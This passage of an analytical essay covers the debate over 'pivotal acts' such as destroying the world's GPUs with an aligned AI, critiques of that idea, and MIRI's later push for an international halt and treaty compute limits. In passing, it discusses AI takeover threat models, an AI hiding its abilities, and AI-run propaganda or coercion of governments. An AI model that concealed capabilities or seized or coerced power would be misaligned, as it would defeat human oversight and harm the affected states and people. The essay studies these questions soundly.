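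US policy on gain-of-function research, the test case, has also changed since then. Early in Donald Trump's second term, *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, reported that he was "poised to ban" the research by executive order. Simon Wain-Hobson's *Biosomething*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, discusses the order as already in force. An American president's order does not bind other countries, and a later president can revoke it, so Yudkowsky's challenge still applies to a worldwide ban. But governments no longer simply ignore the problem.

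Yudkowsky responded more harshly to the sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He asked Critch to describe the global dictatorship that would run the pulse emitters, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He said he talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary such things are, and that a proposal can sound less scary merely because it is vague. Other readers found technical problems with the immune system. Software that recognizes rogue AIs would have to be complex and often updated, so a capable AI could probably hack it. One engineer thought a pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a small warhead, and asked what would happen when the system detected a rogue AI in Russia or China.

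Yudkowsky is right that a process spread over many institutions still needs some way to deal with those who refuse. This weakens Critch's example more than it weakens his objection, because a laboratory acting alone would coerce everyone, including governments that might have agreed.

Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing the two routes. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without the effects of intending it, such as the fear it would cause in other laboratories. Wentworth replied that, even allowing for other people's reactions, aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude". That means at least a hundredfold, and since no probability can be greater than one, the chance of success through many governments would have to be at most 1%. Anyone who gives governments even a 5%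 chance must reject his estimate, and he did not show how he reached it.

Some defenders of pivotal acts were more worried about a taboo on discussing them than about the comparison. They argued that even if humanity would probably survive without such an act, a 10% chance of needing one would be reason to discuss it, because a taboo would leave people unprepared in those cases. They also thought Critch's word "safer" was ambiguous. For example, American regulators reduced the harm that bad COVID-19 tests could do by holding back tests early in the pandemic, but the lack of testing did much more harm. The complaint about a taboo has some force, since Critch did want to discourage loose talk of sabotage, but it doesn't give a laboratory a reason to adopt the plan.

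### What governments would do afterwards

One reader of Critch's first post could not see what an AGI's makers were supposed to do after it had melted all the world's GPUs. Every government would regard the makers as an enemy and would attack unless they could defend themselves. The chip factories would then reopen in a more hostile world, where everyone had a new reason to race.

The defenders agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be enough, and that something would have to stop people from making new ones. They suggested that the AGI could release tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs and are extremely hard to eradicate, or that it could use propaganda to keep governments from objecting. The same reader expected engineers to design chips that the machines would not recognize. He also thought that propaganda good enough to control every government would amount to world government.

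Proponents of a minimal aligned AGI wanted a limited act because a limited AI should be easier to align. But if the AI must also hold off every army and then govern the survivors, or persuade them all, it needs a much wider range of abilities. It might not be much easier to align than an unrestricted one.

A government might protect the team instead of attacking it. Readers of the published transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue discussed this possibility. One suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could make an emergency pact with Singapore. A skeptic answered that larger governments would be very tempted to seize the AGI and the people who understood it. Singapore, the skeptic added, would also face tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed so much of other people's property. One reply was that a country is a less attractive target for threats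 when its ally can find and melt any object it likes.

That may be true, but the protection then comes from a standing threat to every other state. Christiano argues more broadly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that a laboratory able to take away the world's powerful computers could also dictate any other terms it wanted. Existing states would therefore be right to see it as a threat to their existence, even if its only demand was modest. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take such power in secret and how strongly governments would respond to the possibility.

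Fewer governments would object to gentler acts, such as making some people much more intelligent. But anyone who stops other projects against their owners' will has to deal with those owners and their governments.

### Reaching every rival and every backup

An engineer who read Critch's post doubted that the sabotage would work. He compared it with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. Stuxnet's creators knew exactly which machines and control software they were attacking, and probably had the resources of two states. Someone still had to get the worm onto a network with no outside connection, perhaps on a USB drive. By the best estimate he knew of, it destroyed about 10% of the centrifuges.

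Stopping all AI development with a worm would be much harder. AI developers use many versions of several operating systems, along with private software that outsiders have never seen, so the attackers might need hundreds of separate flaws. If the worm acted as soon as it arrived, the first victims would warn the others, and if it waited for a signal, some machines would never receive it. Companies also keep copies of their data offline and spare chips in storage. Even the machines the worm reached might survive, because GPUs are much harder to wreck with software than centrifuges, which spin about a thousand times a second and tear themselves apart if driven wrongly. One video game reportedly ruined some expensive graphics cards, but because of a fault in fewer than 1% of one manufacturer's cards of that model.

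Suppose 50 sites could each restart a dangerous project, and the attack has an independent 95% chance of disabling each one. The chance that it disables all 50 is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8%. Raising the success rate at each site to 99% brings the total only to about 60%. A team that could strike again would not need to get every site the first time. But it would then have to watch the whole world while under attack from the owners.

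Self-replicating machines could solve the coverage problem if somebody could build them. In the engineer's experience, thinking of a solution is less than 1% of the work on a new device. The rest is building it, finding out why it fails and building it again. He wrote that standard electronic parts normally took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and that some took more than a year during the chip shortage of the time. Four rounds of redesign with a 13-week wait in each would take 52 weeks, which is all the time left to a project that has a two-year lead and waits one year for alignment. The project would also have to explain a huge, very odd factory and keep its technicians from talking about it.

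Another reader told the engineer to think of living things instead of factories, because cells already copy themselves and assemble into larger structures from cheap, common ingredients. The engineer granted that the first such machine could make all the others, but somebody would still have to build it, either with an atom-by-atom assembler, which does not exist, or with custom DNA, which is slow and unreliable to make in long sequences. Nobody can settle this without knowing what a superhuman designer would come up with. His objection is strong against an AI only somewhat better than human engineers, but weaker against a superintelligence.

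This objection also applies to a hostile AI, which the engineer said would have to go through the same slow construction to seize power. People who reject the pivotal act on these grounds should therefore expect a hostile takeover to be slower too, and perhaps easier to notice. The cases differ somewhat, since a hostile AI might be able to wait, while a careful project has rivals trying to catch up.

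### Time pressure inside the winning project

Thomas Cederborg (2024) argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that even if the act works perfectly and nobody outside can ever threaten the team again, the people inside could still end up in a hurry.

In Cederborg's scenario, a group of people have been making themselves more intelligent, trying each new version of the method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that turns them into software and gives them unlimited time to think. The AI keeps them calm and sane, and will let them launch a second, far more powerful AI if a majority votes for it. This "Sovereign AI" would reorganize the world according to an alignment target, which is whatever its makers have chosen for it to pursue. A majority can also take away the vote of anyone damaged by the intelligence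 enhancement. The group already has a popular proposal for the target and plans to study it for a very long time.

Then the newest and most capable members realize that the latest version of the method has changed their values. If the others find out, the others will probably take away these members' votes, and no one will protect the things that only the newest members care about. Their best chance is to get the Sovereign AI launched before anyone notices. They are also the most able to persuade the rest, and they have good arguments, since they can truthfully warn that each new generation might secretly have strange values.

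The AI's target may have a flaw nobody has found. People who can build an AI that hits a target are not necessarily good at judging the target. Cederborg gives an example from coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. For years, nobody noticed that one version, which settles disagreements through a kind of parliament of everyone's wishes, gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

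Wentworth objected to Cederborg's original title, which said that a pivotal act might not buy much time. In his view, an act that doesn't buy ample time is not pivotal. Another reader pointed out that uploading fifty researchers counts as pivotal on Arbital even though they might still fail. Cederborg changed the title anyway. This argument about the word "pivotal" did not address the scenario itself, which is open to the objection that it needs many particular things to happen. Cederborg replies that the details are meant to show that at least one such path exists, and that anyone who calls the present neglect of alignment targets safe would have to rule out all the others too. No plan could meet that standard, and a more useful conclusion is that it matters a great deal who may launch the second AI and when.

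In Cederborg's other case, the limited AI answers to a large population of ordinary people, with no uploads or hidden changes. It will launch a Sovereign AI if two thirds of them vote for it. One group has enough votes today, but a minority with different values grows every year. If the group has 70% support and loses one percentage point a year, it will fall below the threshold in a little over three years. The group may launch a Sovereign AI while it still can, even if it doesn't fully understand the AI's alignment target. A rule against any launch for a fixed period would reduce the temptation if people adopted it early and no later majority could repeal it.

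### Whether any one act has to be decisive

All these objections assume that somebody must act decisively, and Christiano denies this. He expects AI systems to improve gradually and become useful for research well before they become catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would either have transformed research and development or have killed people in "more boring ways". He also doesn't expect an AI to hide its best abilities until then, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training would select against an AI that held back. He argues that systems able to double the pace of AI research should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. In most fields, he thinks, checking work is much easier than producing it, so people could use ideas they would not have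 had themselves.

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky gets the politics wrong. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he puts its probability well above the overall chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity. He argues that preferring a secret project that would very probably destroy the world requires extreme confidence that ordinary policy cannot work, and he sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence. Still, Christiano calls a ban on building powerful AI a difficult policy problem, the kind countries have often failed to solve even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and its response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

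The proponents' case against gradual help came up again in the discussion of a post by Raemon (2022), *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. Rob Bensinger, who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, argued that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate steps. His opponent compared AI with a nuclear power station, which engineers protect with many layers of safeguards. He said that a commando raid on the control room would have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but that engineers don't rely on such raids to make reactors safe. He also challenged readers to name a single pivotal act in the past three billion years. Bensinger answered that AGI is new, and that the history of unrelated things is little evidence about it.

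Whether layered safeguards are enough depends on whether every capable developer uses them. Five independent safeguards that each halved the risk would cut a 90% risk to below 3%. A capable developer that used none of them would still carry a 90% risk, and proponents of a pivotal act think one such developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Christiano answers that well-behaved AIs elsewhere would already have taken the opportunities a misaligned AI needs to grow. Raemon took a position in between, holding that small contributions can count but that many vague plans that sound helpful would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

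Raemon's post complained that many people had picked up "pivotal act" from context when MIRI published its 2021 dialogues, without reading the definition, and had begun to use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years. Bensinger thought that even a six-year delay could be pivotal if it came with a second plan that needed only six years. Defenders also complain that critics take the term to mean "take over the world". The definition does not require that, and Critch had limited his first post to acts of force. But the proponents' own standard example was destroying everyone's GPUs, and one defender conceded that preventing anyone from ever building a misaligned AGI takes a great deal of control over the world, and in that sense some taking over.

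### Which objections also apply to a halt by states

A reader of Critch's first post described plans like these as a trade between technical and political ability. In the reader's extreme cases, someone who could build a perfect AI in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. A halt enforced by governments requires no aligned AGI, but it requires more political support. It also resembles what Critch meant by a pivotal process, because many states would each restrict chips and training on their own territory. Yudkowsky's side now has to answer the questions he raised about who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused.

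Critch's worries about hiring and secrecy mostly do not apply to a halt enforced by governments. Governments can pass laws in public, and inspectors who enforce those laws at home are acting legally and do not have to think of themselves as saboteurs. Fear remains a problem with countries outside the agreement. A country that expects airstrikes on its data centers has some of the same reasons to hide and rush its AI work as a company that expects sabotage, and it can retaliate with military force.

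Finding every site is easier under a halt in one respect, since an inspector who misses a site in March can still find it in June. But unlike a secret attack, which has to succeed quickly, a halt has to keep working for as long as the danger lasts.

Internal time pressure would affect a government-enforced halt in almost the same way. A government that expects to lose an election, or a country that expects to lose influence over when AI development resumes, has a motive to end the halt while it can still set the terms. The shrinking majority that Cederborg describes consists of ordinary voters, so the same pressure could arise in any democracy that joins the agreement.

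## The turn to governments and the 2023 call to shut down large training runs

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists the groups its staff most wanted to talk to that year: the leading AI developers, especially OpenAI and DeepMind; other safety researchers; and funders of safety research. MIRI was not trying to persuade governments of anything at the time. These priorities made sense if one of those developers was going to build the aligned AI and MIRI was going to help it understand how. In 2023, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down the same developers' largest training runs.

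### The failed research program

In early 2017, MIRI's senior staff decided that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. They began a new research program and kept most of it secret, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI faster and partly to spare researchers from weighing the danger of publishing each new result. Developers train today's models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's weights to reduce its errors. MIRI hoped to find another way to build capable AI, one whose workings people could follow. This would have given a careful project the kind of AGI that MIRI's 2017 plan called for, which was relatively easy to understand and align.

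At the end of 2019, MIRI's staff thought they were making "steady progress" but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the program to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. But he thought they were moving too slowly, since an alignment method is no use if it arrives after somebody has built AGI. Lack of money does not seem to have been the obstacle, since MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, more than three times its planned spending for 2017.

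MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that the staff would scale back the program and look for "new angles of attack". Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. The search did not go well. One employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

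The failure is better evidence about MIRI than about alignment. MIRI published little of the work, so outsiders can't tell which of Soares's explanations is right. If the staff made mistakes or started from a bad theory, other researchers might still succeed. This didn't reassure MIRI's leaders, because they already thought most other people's alignment proposals would fail too.

The 2017 plan also needed a developer fit to use MIRI's research, and none appeared. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said he had a few ideas he could try on modern AI systems, but he would need a sizable secret project of trustworthy people, and he did not think anyone could run one. In his March 2023 TIME article, he complained that OpenAI intended to have some future AI do the alignment work and that DeepMind had no plan at all.

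### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced online that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to die with slightly more dignity than they otherwise would. Because of the date, some readers hoped he was joking. Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, explained in a comment approved by Yudkowsky and Soares that the only jokes were the title and an answer near the end that let readers treat the post as an April Fools' joke. He added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Five MIRI researchers had answered a survey by Bensinger a year earlier, and their estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from 66% to 98%.

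Yudkowsky gave "dignity" a technical definition. People earn it by improving humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is $p$, the log odds in bits are

$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and each additional bit doubles the odds. If the chance is 50%, one bit raises it to 67%. If it is 0.1%, one bit raises it only to about 0.2%, and it would take ten bits to get to even odds. Someone who counts percentage points would see almost no reward for the work in the second case and might well stop. Someone who counts bits would see the same reward in both. Yudkowsky also thought the work might turn out to matter a great deal if he was wrong about something in a way that made the problem easier, because people would then need to be in a position to take advantage of it.

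He warned readers against acting as if a favorite scheme would work just because everyone is doomed otherwise. In his experience, people who make one such assumption go on to make more. Someone who makes four independent ones, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.16% chance of existing. He also thought desperate schemes were usually harmful, and said he would not violate his ethics for plans that would fail anyway.

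Many readers disliked the slogan more than the reasoning. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls the phrase demotivating and depressing, and questions whether it is the right mindset even for someone who accepts that humanity is very likely doomed. (In card games, an out is a card that could still win the game for a losing player.) Another reader said the phrase amounted to giving up. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that people differ in what motivates them.

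The post did not present government action as a solution. Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world instead, perhaps a year later. He did not propose a worldwide halt, the obvious answer to that problem. In *AGI Ruin*, two months later, he mentioned such a halt only in passing, under a point that began with the claim that people can't just "decide not to build AGI".

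The despair pushed MIRI to speak more openly. Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares now thought survival was more likely if people had much more candid conversations about the danger. They also had more time to write because they were no longer concentrating on alignment research. This shift toward openness began months before ChatGPT's release, though most of the audience already followed the subject.

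### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

As late as October 2022, Soares did not expect governments to help much. Some people in the field hoped for a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that would frighten governments into acting before a fatal one. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) pointed to COVID-19 as a warning shot for biological risks that still led to a global response far short of what the danger required. He considered the reply that governments might do better if sufficiently senior officials urged a sensible response.

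Some critics thought Soares had assumed that governments would be quick and rational, found that they weren't, and wrongly concluded that they were hopeless. As examples of governments doing better, the critics noted that nuclear weapons have spread very slowly and that states have destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons under verification. One reader objected to the nuclear example because the United States and the Soviet Union both had strong reasons to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The objection is fair, but the United States and China could have similar reasons to keep other countries from building superintelligence if both came to fear it more than they feared each other.

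OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Some of MIRI's staff had not expected such capable systems, and they now thought it more plausible that AGI would need few or no new algorithmic ideas. Public opinion was more encouraging. In February 2023, Yudkowsky told the hosts of the podcast Bankless that AI was going to destroy humanity and that there was little anyone could do about it. One of them said the episode had left him shaken. According to the *Transcript* of a follow-up session, the same host later asked Yudkowsky about a line he had heard from someone at MIRI, "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

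Friends then told Yudkowsky that many people outside the industry, when they first heard about the danger, said that maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of talking to people in the field, and it gave him "a tiny flash of hope". "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he told an interviewer soon after the TIME article appeared. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly."

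This was weak evidence because it came to him secondhand and mostly concerned first reactions. People often agree that something sounds dangerous without being willing to give anything up to prevent it. In the same interview, Yudkowsky said that nobody in government had contacted him in a way that made him think they understood the broad outline of the problem.

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from new technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Yudkowsky respected the signatories and thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he did not sign, because he thought they were "asking for too little to solve" the problem.

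Yudkowsky's main complaint was that the proposed six-month pause was too short. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, which would be 30 years, or 60 times the length of the pause. That figure is a loose analogy, but his complaint does not depend on it. A six-month pause is useful to someone who has a plan and needs six more months to carry it out, and he said he would have supported the pause if anyone had such a plan.

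Not everyone who shared his fears thought they had to choose between the letter and a stronger demand. One admirer of the TIME article said he would sign the letter anyway, to build momentum and show how many people were worried, and would sign a stronger one if one appeared. Refusing to sign was reasonable if the letter would lead the public to think six months was enough, but a mistake if the letter would get people used to the idea of stopping.

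### What the TIME article asked for

Yudkowsky published his alternative in TIME on 29 March. He argued that many AI researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because they thought others would continue without them. Each might prefer that everyone stop, but none could make that happen by quitting. He therefore asked the rest of humanity to step in. Most of his demands close a gap that the others would leave.

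He wanted the ban on new large training runs to be indefinite because nobody can say in advance when alignment researchers will be ready. A fixed end date would also give developers a reason to buy chips and prepare their next models while they waited. The ban had to be worldwide because a developer forbidden to train a model in one country can train it in another.

Governments would also shut down the large GPU clusters on which developers train their most powerful models. If the clusters kept running, someone could break the ban by starting a new training run on them. Closing them would make a violation slower and easier to notice. It would also cost far more than the ban alone, since companies use the same kinds of chips to run existing models for their customers.

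Yudkowsky's later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes a somewhat less drastic version. The specialized chips for training and running large AIs would go to a limited number of data centers and operate only under international supervision. This would allow some uses of AI that closing every large cluster would end.

Yudkowsky also wanted a ceiling on how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and he wanted governments to lower it over the years. A fixed ceiling would slowly stop working, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a ceiling that starts at $C_0$ would have to fall after $t$ years to

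$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

Yudkowsky named no starting figure for the ceiling. If it started at 10²⁵ FLOP, it would fall to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after five years, an amount of computation that would take one H100 about 16 months at its rated speed. After ten years it would be about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take the same chip two days. By then inspectors would have to worry about single machines instead of large data centers. These figures may be too pessimistic, because algorithms might improve more slowly if nobody could test new ones on large models. But Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that algorithmic progress would also have to stop, and in TIME he asked only that governments lower the ceiling to compensate for it.

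Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries, partly because a misaligned superintelligence would be as deadly in an army's data center as in a company's. Another reason is that if the United States went first, China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage, and it would hardly believe this if the Pentagon kept training large models. He was tempted to allow one exception, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where they start talking or planning. He said he would drop even that at once if it complicated matters.

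Governments would also track every GPU sold, because otherwise they would have no good way of knowing whether someone was quietly collecting enough chips for a new cluster. Tracking sales would not by itself locate chips people already owned, and Yudkowsky did not explain how governments would find them. He asked for immediate agreements among many countries so that the forbidden work could not move abroad. He wanted diplomats to treat extinction as a danger all countries shared and to dismiss talk of an arms race as foolish. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement had a rogue data center, governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

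In the article, Yudkowsky listed what he thought survival required, but wrote almost nothing about how governments would agree to it or check that they were complying. He did not try to choose demands that politicians would find easy. He thought he owed the people who were saying "maybe we should not" an honest account of how much it would take.

### The cost of waiting

One reader of the article objected to the moratorium itself, arguing that treatments to stop aging may be too complicated for human doctors to develop without advanced AI. The reader estimated that between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people would die of aging during a 30-year ban. Even the lower estimate is about 24% of the roughly eight billion people alive in 2023. If the ban caused all of those deaths, someone who cares only about people alive today would have to believe that it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 24 percentage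 points to support it.

Yudkowsky would easily pass that test, since he thinks extinction is close to certain without a halt and that a halt would give people a chance, but someone who puts the risk at 1% would fail it. The calculation assumes that aligned AGI would arrive at once and cure aging immediately, and it ignores future generations. A more realistic delay in curing aging would make a ban look much better.

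The same reader doubted that anyone would learn much during a ban, because engineers usually learn by building things and watching them fail. Yudkowsky agrees that engineers usually learn this way, but he sees that as a reason not to build something whose first serious failure kills everyone. They disagree about whether people can learn enough from small, safe systems or from theory. MIRI's experience with theory is not encouraging, since its researchers had worked on alignment for years and had abandoned their most ambitious program.

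Other people who worried about AI feared that the article would fail and cost them credibility with those who wanted to make AI safe and still use it. One wrote at first that it would just alienate people, but soon reported that it had attracted far more attention than expected and began to see how it could bring much more investment into alignment. Another reader showed the article to four friends outside the field. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought slowing down drastically was sensible because experts took the possibility seriously. Another favored safeguards but thought the article was overwrought.

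### MIRI's strategy in 2024

The reaction over the rest of 2023 encouraged MIRI's staff. The TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and a reporter asked about it at a White House briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in AI, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, attended a US Senate forum. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was, which Bourgon would not have predicted at the start of the year.

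In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. The policy goal was an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from reckless or malicious developers. The communications staff would explain the danger to the public, mainly to make such an agreement more likely. MIRI would still do some alignment research, but its leaders were less hopeful that it would succeed in time unless governments delayed smarter-than-human AI.

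If governments were not ready for a halt, Bourgon suggested as a more modest aim that they build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to close a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. Officials could prepare this way without first agreeing that the danger was real. The switch would help only if they recognized the danger in time, and Yudkowsky's account of the first critical try gives little reason to expect a clear warning.

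He gave two reasons for the change. MIRI's "hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined", and its public work had gone better than expected. Until recently, he wrote, the staff had put "much more hope" in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult to get and enforce. The April newsletter from MIRI (2024) repeated both reasons and added that the new hope in agreements to "hit the brakes" was relative. In January, Bourgon called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and said that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

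Part of the argument for a halt was that AGI might arrive before alignment research was finished. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI, and the median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who said 52. If making superintelligence safe takes 30 years, a figure based on a loose analogy by Yudkowsky, and AGI arrives in nine, alignment research will finish 21 years too late, so delaying AGI may be worth more than adding researchers. The size of the gap means very little, because the analogy is loose and the forecasts come from a small group of colleagues who talk to one another often. But almost any estimate that puts AGI well before a solution to alignment leads to the same conclusion.

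MIRI staff member Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new order of priorities. In a note to the announcement, she wrote that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage beyond the short term. She expected more from convincing laboratories and scientific advisers, ideally with experiments, than from hoping for strong regulation within three years. She also thought regulators would need technical standards that nobody had yet written. MIRI went on to build a Technical Governance Team, which studied AI companies' own safety policies, looked for better standards and advised policymakers. The team later drafted the agreements. Its research differed from the 2017 program because it addressed how to stop an AI project instead of how to build one safely.

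### Whether the proponents changed their minds about governments

One reading of these events is that the proponents reversed themselves. When Ngo suggested restricting computing power in 2021, Yudkowsky pointed to the failure of treaties against biological weapons, and in April 2022 he told Critch to get dangerous virus research banned first. Soares was still skeptical about governments that October. Less than six months later, Yudkowsky was asking governments to track every GPU in the world, although nobody had banned the virus research. In January 2024, MIRI announced that recent developments had "changed our minds".

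The other reading is that the proponents wanted the same thing all along and only changed their view of who should do it. Melting all the world's GPUs and closing all the large clusters would stop the same projects. The 2017 plan was to end the acute risk period, and Bourgon used the same phrase in 2024 when he hoped humanity might take on a "megaproject" to end it. *AGI Ruin* shows that Yudkowsky had thought of a worldwide stop before ChatGPT existed. In an addendum to the TIME article, he wrote that he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives to this "last resort" because he did not expect it to be available when needed. He still did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

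He could hold that view and still publish the article. "Death with Dignity" treats raising a tiny chance of survival as worth the effort, even if the chance stays tiny. In the interview about the article, he said it would be foolish and "lack dignity" not to say what ought to be done. So the article is weak evidence that he had become optimistic about governments.

A person can also switch plans without becoming more optimistic about the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2017 gave an aligned AI a 5% chance of ending the danger and governments a 1% chance. If the research then fails and the 5% falls to 0.1%, governments become the better hope even though their chance is still 1%. Bourgon's remark that policy is very unlikely to work but better than the alternatives fits this pattern.

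The failure of the research program probably does not fully explain why Soares and Yudkowsky turned to governments. They gave up on the program in December 2020 but did not begin campaigning for a halt until 2023. In those two years they looked for other research ideas, argued with colleagues, wrote long accounts of why they expected to fail, and told people who suggested political solutions that those would not work. They changed course after ChatGPT came out, when they found that strangers were willing to listen.

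I think they kept their goal and changed their minds about governments, but by less than the contrast between 2022 and 2023 suggests. Yudkowsky still doubted, as he always had, that every developer would hold back voluntarily. He wrote in the addendum that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable even if many people suddenly decided they wanted to live, which is why he wanted a coalition ready to act against countries that refused. In *AGI Ruin*, too, he had objected mainly to relying on powerful actors to restrain themselves. In 2023 he was surprised that ordinary people did not need years of argument before they considered stopping.

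That surprise removes only some of the grounds for the earlier skepticism. By January 2024 MIRI had seen that the public, leading scientists and some senators would discuss extinction seriously, but it had not seen any government stop a training run or give up an advantage over a rival. Soares's example had been COVID-19. Most governments treated it as a serious danger but, in his view, did not do enough to guard against worse ones.

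## What an international agreement would ban and how it would be checked

In a 2023 article, Yudkowsky called for a cap on the computing power used in training, but did not specify where to set it or how countries would catch one another cheating. Three draft treaties have since addressed both questions. All three would control AI mainly through its hardware, because inspectors can find chips more easily than software.

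### Two earlier drafts

Eight months after the article, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. The ban would cover making, owning and using these systems, so countries would have had to switch off GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one estimate. Developers of systems that take between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules. Governments would practice stopping a training run in an emergency, and their leaders would have a hotline for warnings about AI.

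Miotti's draft relied on each country to report its own large concentrations of advanced hardware. It committed governments only to negotiate about independent inspections and an international agency. A government could cheat by leaving a data center off its list, and nobody would have the right to inspect it until those negotiations succeeded.

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, covers checking in far more detail. It was part of the answer to members of both houses of Congress who had asked what legislation would help. MIRI called it a starting point and warned that its staff, who are not policy experts, might have made foolish mistakes. The draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors. Fifteen countries would sit on the agency's council, including the five permanent members of the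 UN Security Council, and most decisions would need only a majority. The draft would also limit how many chips anyone could keep unmonitored, require monitoring of chip factories, and restrict research. Notes to the articles describe older treaties with similar provisions.

The MIRI agreement of November 2025 keeps the earlier draft's numerical limits and most of its articles, but puts the United States and China in charge. It also requires developers to get written permission for medium-sized training runs, whereas the earlier draft let them go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

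### How much training the agreement allows

Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. A developer planning a larger run would first have to show them the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during the run and stop it if the model's abilities worried them. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors could also search the code for new methods, which would be a sign of forbidden research. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, though the authorities could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

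The agreement sets a lower limit on further training of existing models. After the first and usually largest stage of training, developers improve a model's skills and behavior through post-training. The agreement bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and counts any new training of an older model as post-training. Scher and colleagues point out that people have already downloaded many powerful models. Governments can't recover those copies, but they might be able to prevent large improvements to them. Companies could still run their existing models for customers (inference).

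The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, well below what leading developers were using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of that year, took about three times that much compute to train. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives a figure of about 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit.

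Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training, which inspectors can estimate in advance. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake before you can see the edge. This is a good reason to set a low limit, but not a reason to choose 10²⁴ over a figure three times higher or lower. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as a conservative starting point that negotiators could change.

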